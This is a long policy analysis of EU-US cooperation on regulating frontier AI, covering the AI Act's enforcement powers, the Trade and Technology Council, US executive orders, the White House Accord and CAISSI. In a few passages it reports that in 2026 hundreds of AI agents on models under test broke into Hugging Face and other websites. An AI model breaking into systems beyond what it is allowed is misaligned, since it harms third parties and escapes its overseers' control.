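# Can the US government be a constructive partner to the EU in regulating advanced AI?

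## The two governments and the rules each has for advanced AI

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. A model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise contracts or look for security flaws without being built for any one of those jobs, and other companies build products on top of it. Since 2024, the European Union has had a binding law that covers such models, the AI Act. The United States has no federal equivalent, yet American companies develop most of these models. This is why people in Brussels and Washington ask whether the US government can be a constructive partner to the EU in regulating them.

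Europe has long trailed the US in building advanced AI models, and it still does. In 2024, Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI* listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among the few developers with the resources to dominate the field. The European companies it named, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, were start-ups trying to catch up. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* said Europe had no frontier AI companies of its own. Money is part of the reason. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which a group of independent experts wrote in 2026, concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would cost so much.

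Advanced AI's users and harms are spread much more widely than its developers. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing two models, more than 700 AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) running on them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists European, Australian and American websites among the targets of this and similar incidents. A failed test inside an American company can affect Europe before the company has sold the model.

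### What the AI Act asks of developers

An American developer with European customers falls under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the rules cover companies established outside the EU once they place a model on the EU market. This includes first releasing it through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or someone else's app. Purely internal use also counts if the model is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

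*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and give it to the regulator on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless their model belongs to the Act's upper category.

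That category is the model with systemic risk, roughly a model capable enough to do serious damage across the Union to health, safety, public security or fundamental rights. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under *Article 52* in the same edition, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue then that its model does not belong in the category.

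Computation is a useful proxy for capability because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold becomes worse at identifying the models it was meant to cover. The drafters anticipated this, and the Commission can change the threshold without revising the whole Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cited an estimate of tens of millions of euros for training a model that reaches the threshold, which was already modest by industry standards.

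A provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives in their 2024 wording:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
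- protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattack.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over the AI. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed, or by convincing the Commission that another method is adequate.

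How far these duties apply to models still in the laboratory is disputed, and the July incidents raised that question. Some lawyers hold that the Act does not apply to a model still in testing. The text gives them a good argument, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. But Article 55 requires providers to address risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico notes that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. If a court rejected it, the EU would have much less authority over accidents like those of 2026.

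### How Brussels can enforce it

The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises these duties. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that the Commission has exclusive powers over general-purpose models. This is convenient for US officials, who have one counterpart in Brussels instead of 27 in the national capitals. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. An alert needs the support of only a simple majority of the panel's members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

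Developers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. (The EU did postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, to December 2027 and August 2028. That delay, which Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes, did not hold up enforcement against model developers.)

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The mildest formal power is a request for information, which carries a deadline and the threat of a fine. If the answers leave gaps, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* in the European Commission's edition lets it evaluate the model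 itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code.

In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) first made clear how much access to a model the Commission can request. It can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would want to steal), access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch how the regulator tests the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure, based only on a provisional finding that the developer broke the rules.

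*Article 93* in the European Commission's edition lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, but only where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. These requirements are worded as "requests", but *Article 101* in the same edition makes refusal a ground for a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. (Press reports of fines up to 7% refer to other parts of the Act.) Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel,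 reduce or increase the fine.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. That seems right on paper, but the Commission's public use of them has been cautious so far. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests. It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. Some newspapers have called this an investigation, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told ECO that it was the usual first step and that investigations were still possible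 (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

The EU's weaker side is its capacity to check developers' claims. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complain to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the means to check them. The Commission has started to do this. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was setting up its own secure test environments.

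### What the United States has instead

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, though members of both parties have proposed bills that would require audits, incident reports, evaluations before release and ways to shut down a dangerous system. The Trump administration relies on voluntary arrangements. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord, a September 2026 agreement with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The Commerce Department has a testing and standards centre, CAISSI. In the autumn, President Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force, which is not a regulator.

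A few US states have passed binding rules for AI developers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks (written plans for handling severe risks) and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's law covers only internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. EU officials are therefore more likely to find a counterpart with legal powers over developers in California's government than in the federal government, but state officials cannot make commitments on behalf of the United States.

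### Why each side might want the other, and why it might not

Before August 2026, the EU could inspect an advanced model only if the developer agreed. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access. According to The Decoder, the British AI Security Institute was the only government body to have tested Mythos directly. The Commission can now compel access, but its leverage is still the European market. Withdrawing a model from that market punishes the developer but also takes the model away from every European company and hospital that uses it. If access to frontier AI matters as much as *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* argues, the Commission will hesitate to use this sanction, its heaviest, and a cooperative US government would help it a good deal.

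Information is another reason. Virkkunen told ECO that developers report incidents to the Commission, but that it lacks the overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves do not always know what their agents have been doing. Several US states are also investigating, and whatever American authorities find would give the Commission some of the information it lacks.

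The US government has its own reasons to stay in regular contact with the EU's AI Office. No federal frontier AI law lets an American agency demand what the AI Office can demand, so the Office may learn things about American models that the US government does not know. American companies also have money at stake in Europe, where the Commission can impose an interim ban quickly. Regular contact would give the US government a chance to hear of a problem early and argue about the technical facts before the Commission decides.

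Each government could also regulate advanced AI alone, up to a point. The EU has a law that needs no American consent, and it deals with the companies directly. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a Commission official who says that OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission on their incidents before these became public. The developers are based in the US, so the US government can call them in without a treaty. It may even benefit somewhat from European rules without doing anything itself, if companies apply one set of practices worldwide to keep their European customers. Brookings raised that possibility in 2024 but said it was too early to tell.

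The case for the EU regulating alone is strong for routine supervision but weaker for competition between developers. Cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports Virkkunen's warning that intense global competition may lead companies to release products without enough testing. The EU can delay a release in Europe, but it cannot remove an American company's reasons for rushing one at home.

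### Regulating alongside, and regulating identically

The US government has no statute equivalent to the EU's on advanced AI, so it cannot meet a test of partnership that requires the same thresholds, duties and penalties on both sides. Much of the pessimism about transatlantic cooperation comes from applying that test, which is the wrong one.

It would have failed that test in 2024 as well, when the two sides were much closer. President Biden's 2023 executive order also sorted models by training computation, but its initial reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The EU would have classified a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations as carrying systemic risk, but its developer would not have had to report it under the order's threshold. The order concentrated on risks to security, the economy and public health, while the EU also counted discrimination at scale and harm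 to human rights. Even so, Brookings found that the two frameworks agreed on the need for documentation, model evaluation and cybersecurity.

The US and the EU could regulate advanced AI alongside each other without a common statute. Each would keep its own law and its own reasons for having it, and they would cooperate where their work overlaps. They could use tests that both accept as sound, share incident reports, and call each other before pulling a model from the market. This would require a US government that can keep its commitments for years, which Biden's executive order on AI could not guarantee. Brookings pointed out that a later president could revoke the order at will, and President Trump did so in January 2025.

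The lack of a US statute also limits how closely the two governments can regulate alongside each other. Two agencies can compare test results with only an understanding between them. Accepting an American audit in place of its own check would be a much bigger step for the AI Office, which would want to know what standard the auditor applied and what happens to a company that fails. Under a voluntary accord, a company that fails may face no consequences.

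## How to judge a regulatory partner, and the record from 2021 to 2025

Governments readily call each other partners, so the table below lists five tests based on conduct that an outsider can observe. The tests are a new proposal and do not come from any treaty or official document, so other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible oversight at home | A public authority can find out how developers handle severe risks, and can act if they do too little | Developers alone decide what to disclose, and no authority can make them do more |
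| Shared tests and warnings | The two governments exchange test results and tell each other about dangerous incidents within days | They exchange general information, and each learns of the other's findings from the press |
| No punishment for enforcement | The US argues, lobbies or supports a company in court | The US answers a fine or order under EU law with tariffs, sanctions or an end to cooperation |
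| Predictable access to the technology | US limits on exporting models and chips follow published rules, with notice and a way to object | Access changes without warning, or becomes a bargaining chip in unrelated disputes |
| Commitments that last | A new administration keeps the commitment, or needs a slow and public procedure to leave it | The commitment lapses when the people who made it leave office |

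The hardest distinction to make is between pressure and punishment. Governments routinely lobby for their companies, so an American ambassador who complains in Brussels about a fine is doing a normal job. But if Washington punishes the EU for the fine with a tariff, the Commission has to weigh the cost to European carmakers before it acts on a dangerous AI model.

How much the EU can rely on the rest of what a partner offers depends on whether the partner's commitments last. A warning system that worked for three years and then stopped would still have been useful, but the AI Office could not safely close its own test laboratory and rely on that system instead.

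### The Trade and Technology Council and its AI roadmap

From 2021 to 2024, the main forum for EU-US work on AI was the Trade and Technology Council. The European Commission proposed the Council to the incoming Biden administration, and leaders launched it at a summit in June 2021 (Brattberg 2024, *Adaptation or Atrophy?*). The EU hoped for better market access and joint standards for new technologies, while the Biden administration mainly wanted European agreement on China. Ministers met six times, first in Pittsburgh in September 2021 and last in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. Officials in ten working groups did the detailed work between meetings.

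The Council's main product on AI was a plan. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) is dated 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It provided for three expert groups, on terminology, on standards and tools, and on monitoring risks. The two sides intended to build:

- a public collection of methods for measuring AI risks;
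- a tracker of existing and emerging risks, which would draw on data about real incidents;
- tests and evaluations that would work on both sides of the Atlantic.

If the groups had finished all of this, the AI Office would have started work in 2024 with much of what it needs to share tests and warnings.

But the Roadmap imposed no obligations. Under its terms, the collection of methods "does not constrain or prejudge the regulatory activities of the two parties". The cover note to the European Commission's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), sent to the member states with the Roadmap, cites the EU's procedure for "non-binding instruments". Weeks later, in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, Jeanmaire (2023) called the Council the premier platform for transatlantic coordination on AI but thought its non-binding nature would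 ultimately limit its impact.

The expert groups' most complete product was a shared glossary. The first edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2023 with 65 terms. One is "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants false examples in the data a model learns from. The experts merged a definition from an EU advisory group with one from the American side. They then asked outsiders for comments and received 34 contributions. The *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition*, published in April 2024, added 13 terms and amended 24.

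A glossary is useful because two laboratories that mean different things by "accuracy" can't compare their results. However, the first edition left out every term that legislators on either side were then defining, so as not to interfere with them, and these were the terms most likely to carry legal duties later.

According to the European Commission, the groups had also mapped each side's involvement in international standards work by late 2023. There is little record of later work. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), which ministers issued at Leuven, reports the updated glossary and promises progress on the Roadmap in its AI passage. It announces no collection of methods, no risk tracker and no joint test of a model.

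The Council did better on other subjects. Brattberg credits its working groups with helping the two sides agree quickly on sanctions and export controls after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The two sides also ran an early warning system for disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. The Leuven statement says the system had already proved useful in monitoring the markets for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and that both sides intended to extend it for three years. So American and European officials could share warnings in a sensitive industry when they had a specific arrangement for doing so, but they never made one for AI models.

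The Council did little about open disputes. When the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's 2022 climate law, angered Europeans with subsidies that they saw as discriminatory, the leaders set up a task force outside the Council. American officials repeatedly asked to discuss the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two EU laws on online platforms, but the EU repeatedly refused to do so in the Council. Brattberg thinks the Council still gave them a useful place to voice concerns, but an American judging the EU as a partner could fairly cite these refusals.

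### The Hiroshima code

The Council's work also contributed to a G7 agreement. Brattberg traces the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, partly to a voluntary code of conduct that the EU and the US had drafted together. That October, the process produced its own code, which the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes as voluntary guidance for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems.

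Brookings argued in 2024 that the code would change industry practice substantially only if it had an enforcement mechanism or a credible link to coming regulation. The G7 chose publicity, which is weaker. According to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find ways of monitoring how companies apply the code. The OECD wrote a questionnaire about risk management and publishes the answers. It announced the first reports, from 19 organisations, in *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

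These reports only let a regulator compare what companies claim about themselves. The OECD does not review or verify what organisations submit, and it warns that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework. An AI Office official could use a report to prepare questions for a developer, but not as grounds for ending an inquiry.

Still, the reporting system went ahead after the administration that helped create it left office. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives its launch date as 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after President Trump took office. In June 2026 the OECD (2026) presented a second version, which the French G7 presidency also promoted. Its simpler process is intended to help smaller companies take part.

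### A dialogue between two new offices

At Leuven, the European AI Office agreed to start a dialogue with the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The European Commission (2024) listed this first among the meeting's results. The two offices planned to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and future trends in the technology.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute and the European AI Office held their technical dialogue in Washington on 11 July 2024. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, housed the institute and recorded the discussion in *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024). The three main topics were watermarking (ways to mark and recognise AI-generated content), computing infrastructure for governments, and AI for the public good, particularly weather modelling. Both offices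 also repeated that they wanted an international network of similar institutes.

The first meeting covered watermarking, which is a real regulatory problem and a reasonable first topic, but NIST's account doesn't mention joint tests of an advanced model or what either office would do if it found a dangerous one. The dialogue was still very new when Donald Trump won the presidential election, less than four months after that meeting.

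### A treaty that has not entered into force

The most ambitious item on paper was the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eunews (2024) listed the United States and the EU among the first ten signatories.

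The convention binds a country only after that country ratifies it. President Biden's government signed it with four and a half months left in office, but the United States has not ratified it. The European Parliament consented to it in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026.

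The convention does not yet bind anyone because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories in late October 2026, and only the EU had ratified. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

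American ratification might also have changed less than expected. The convention lets each party choose whether to apply its principles directly to private companies, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has. The EU will rely mainly on its existing AI Act. A US government could have ratified the convention, pointed to voluntary commitments as its appropriate measures, and left American developers with no new duties. The Europeans would have had a good argument that this was not enough, but it would have taken a long time to resolve.

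### What changed in 2025

President Biden's executive order on AI contained the only federal duty that resembled the AI Act's. Developers of very large models had to tell the government how they trained and secured them, who held the weights, and what adversarial tests had found. According to Brookings, this duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national security. When Brookings published its comparison in 2024, no existing model was known to have crossed the order's computation threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

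Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He told world leaders that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the EU and about 60 countries supported. The British government, which had hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, also declined. The declaration was not binding and set no rules for developers, so the refusal is weaker evidence of the US position on regulation than the speech is.

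In March, NIST told the scientists who worked with it to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias" instead. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission centred on American innovation. (A second renaming later made it CAISSI.)

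The Trade and Technology Council ended without an announcement of comparable size. Eunews (2024) had reported from Leuven that both sides would use the election period to reflect on lessons and possible ways forward. By March 2025, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) expected the Council to matter less than before (*Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, 2025). Ministers did not meet again after Leuven. On its website for the Council's outside contributors, *Welcome to the Trade and Technology Council Community*, the European Commission dates the Council's work to 2021-2024, calls the format "no longer active", and gives 30 September 2026 as the site's closing date.

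Some work continued under other names. The German Marshall Fund notes that the administration's AI Action Plan directed the renamed institute to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The White House budget office told federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, in language close to Biden's. The United States also stayed in the international network of AI institutes, which dropped "safety" from its name. The Fund advises Europeans to pitch projects to Washington as work on catastrophic risk or cybersecurity instead of "AI safety". That seems sensible for projects such as joint tests, but relabelling can't replace a reporting duty that no longer exists.

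### The record against the tests

The Biden administration narrowly passes the test of oversight at home. Its 2023 order legally required developers to give the federal government some information about the largest models, though at first it covered no existing model. Nelson, in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape*, says the administration otherwise relied mainly on existing laws, industry support and voluntary guidelines, including commitments from 15 leading companies. Nelson helped make that policy as a White House official, so the account is not a hostile one. The federal government failed the test in 2025, when it dropped this requirement and put nothing binding in its place. California passed a law on advanced AI that year, but in December President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

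Neither administration met the standard for shared tests and warnings. The officials of 2021 to 2024 were friendly and hard-working, and they exchanged general information about AI, but they announced no exchange of test results on an advanced model and no arrangement for warning each other about incidents. In 2025 the US stayed in the international network, which kept a channel open but was not enough to meet the standard.

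It is too early to judge from this period alone whether Washington would punish the EU for enforcing its AI rules, because the Commission's enforcement powers over model developers had not yet begun. The Biden administration responded to the EU's platform laws by asking for talks and complaining when it didn't get them, which is acceptable from a partner. The signs were worse in 2025. Nelson describes an administration that, during a tariff dispute, signalled opposition to the AI Act and suggested that it might defend American technology companies against European oversight.

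Both administrations gave the EU reason to worry about access. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration, though friendly to the EU, published an export rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to 17 of the EU's 27 member states, splitting the single market in two. The less friendly Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. Europeans were better off without the rule, but a reversal within four months makes US policy hard to predict.

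The United States failed most clearly at making commitments that last. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of his inauguration, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council lapsed within months, and the United States has not ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI. One change of government is a small sample, but it is the only one since the cooperation on AI began. The Trade and Technology Council was set up because relations had gone so badly under the first Trump administration.

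### Was the cooperation abandoned, or too thin to bind?

Advice to the EU depends on how one reads this history. If the United States was a real partner until 2025 and then withdrew, the EU should wait for a friendlier president and rebuild the cooperation. If the cooperation never bound anyone, rebuilding it as it was would repeat the mistake.

There is good evidence that the US abandoned the cooperation. Ministers and officials spent a great deal of time on the Council over three years. Brattberg acknowledges its failures but rejects the charge that it was merely a "talk shop" and describes real progress at the technical level. Several projects were also too new to judge. The AI Office and the AI Safety Institute had been talking for less than a year when the US administration changed, and nobody can know whether they would have moved from weather models to testing frontier models. The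 2025 decisions were also deliberate, since a government that had merely lost interest would not have told scientists which words to delete.

One way to choose between the readings is to look at how easily the Trump administration could leave the earlier commitments. Leaving solid commitments would have required a formal withdrawal, a vote in Congress or at least a dispute with the EU, and leaving these required none of them. The revoked order was domestic policy. Either side could end the Council's work by no longer scheduling meetings, the Roadmap stated that it had no effect on regulation, and the US had never ratified the treaty and could leave it unratified.

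The cooperation was too limited to bind the US, which did abandon it but lost little by doing so. Brattberg warned in mid-2024 that a less cooperative leadership could easily discard much of what the Council had agreed.

A lack of rules to coordinate explains the Council's thin results on advanced AI better than bad faith does. On Russia, both governments already had export control laws, and the Council helped them use these together. But the AI Act became law only in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the American reporting duty had barely started when President Trump revoked it. With almost no rules to enforce, officials worked on definitions. The EU has had enforceable rules on its side since August 2026.

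Brattberg proposed anchoring the most promising work in agencies or industry projects, where it would be harder for a new president to dismantle. Later events only partly support this. The AI Safety Institute was an agency, but the Commerce Department changed its name and mission within five months. The OECD's reporting system and the network of institutes survived with American participants. Other governments had a stake in both, so Washington could not have closed either one by leaving.

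## Who in the US executive branch can make and keep a commitment

President Trump ended most of the earlier cooperation without needing anyone's consent, so a European official should first ask where an American office gets its authority. An office created by the president can move quickly, but he can close it or give it new orders the same day. An agency that enforces an act of Congress has more durable authority, because a new president cannot repeal the act alone. But Congress has passed no act on frontier AI, so every promise the executive branch makes about these models depends on either the current president's wishes or a law written for another purpose.

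### The White House and its order of 2 June 2026

The White House can promise more than any other counterpart, since the president directs the departments and can settle disputes between them. It also set up the main federal arrangement for checking models before release, in an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a process that works roughly like this:

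1. The government measures a model's cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

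Participation is voluntary for developers. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or clearance before release, and nobody can enforce the order in court. It also covers only the danger from hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall outside the NSA's category, though it could still be a model with systemic risk under the AI Act.

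The classified benchmarks are a problem for the EU. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the order does not provide for sharing them with foreign governments. The AI Office could learn from a developer that the NSA had designated its model without learning why.

Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing event for the order planned for 21 May because he disliked an earlier text, and told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead. He then signed a later version without a ceremony. PPC Land notes that the order revived a form of review before release 17 months after he had revoked Biden's order. Most Europeans would welcome this second reversal, but the president can reverse the policy again just as easily.

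### What the White House Accord covers

The Accord is a promise by companies, and the government promises little in it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026, after the summer's incidents. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The text fits on one page. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, each company agrees to have:

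- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes them if they don't;
- an independent external auditor who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

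All of this reporting stays inside the company. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, note that the Accord neither requires companies to notify regulators nor sets deadlines for reporting. It therefore gives European and American authorities no information directly, but it could still help the AI Office indirectly. The Office can demand information from developers under the AI Act, and an audit report is easier to demand if it already exists.

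The companies have since accepted some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting with members of the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same date. These commitments improve on a general promise because an outsider can check, for example, whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, although a company that misses a date breaks no law.

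Turning the Accord into law or detailed common standards may be slow. According to Crowell & Moring, the text only suggests that it may make sense "over time" to write these steps into law. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, and the firm warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development, so company lawyers may be wary of detailed common standards.

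### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. No other US body on AI has such good access to the president.

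The Force may not exist for long. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of the charter that Politico obtained, reports that Wiles can extend the Force's work or move its functions to another agency. If the AI Office agreed on a warning procedure with the Force in January, it could not be sure that its contacts would still be in place in March.

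At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord, and the dates of 3 December are the most concrete result to date.

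Michael's assignment, the one most relevant to the EU, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). In the week of the first meeting, the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes examining whether the law should require such notification. If the Force recommends such a requirement, the US would move much closer to the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, though Congress would probably have to pass the law.

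Foreign governments do not appear in the Force's announced programme. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the Force will consult: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Clayton's main job involves regular exchanges with allied intelligence services, but the Commission's AI Office is not one. National governments in Europe may therefore hear about a dangerous model from Washington before the Commission does.

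### CAISSI

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the AI Office's closest technical equivalent in the US. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI until the autumn of 2026. The latest name fits an order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* quotes the instruction that agencies "will not acknowledge" the old term. Anyone who drafts a joint text with American officials will have to work around this, since the EU's law is called the Artificial Intelligence Act.

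The first renaming brought a bigger change in the centre's role. The Commerce Department made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and best practice. It also told the centre to represent American interests abroad by guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The AI Office's natural partner therefore has instructions to resist the kind of rules the Office enforces. Scientists on both sides can still compare test methods, but CAISSI is unlikely to help enforce the AI Act.

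CAISI cannot compel a developer to do anything. It relies on voluntary agreements, which have given it considerable access. In May 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model itself can do.

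The UK AI Security Institute has about six to eight times CAISI's budget and, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, more than three times its staff. Published budget figures differ, mostly for the American institute. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Lee and Hedlin in Delo give $15 million against almost $90 million. Neither article names the budget document behind its figure.

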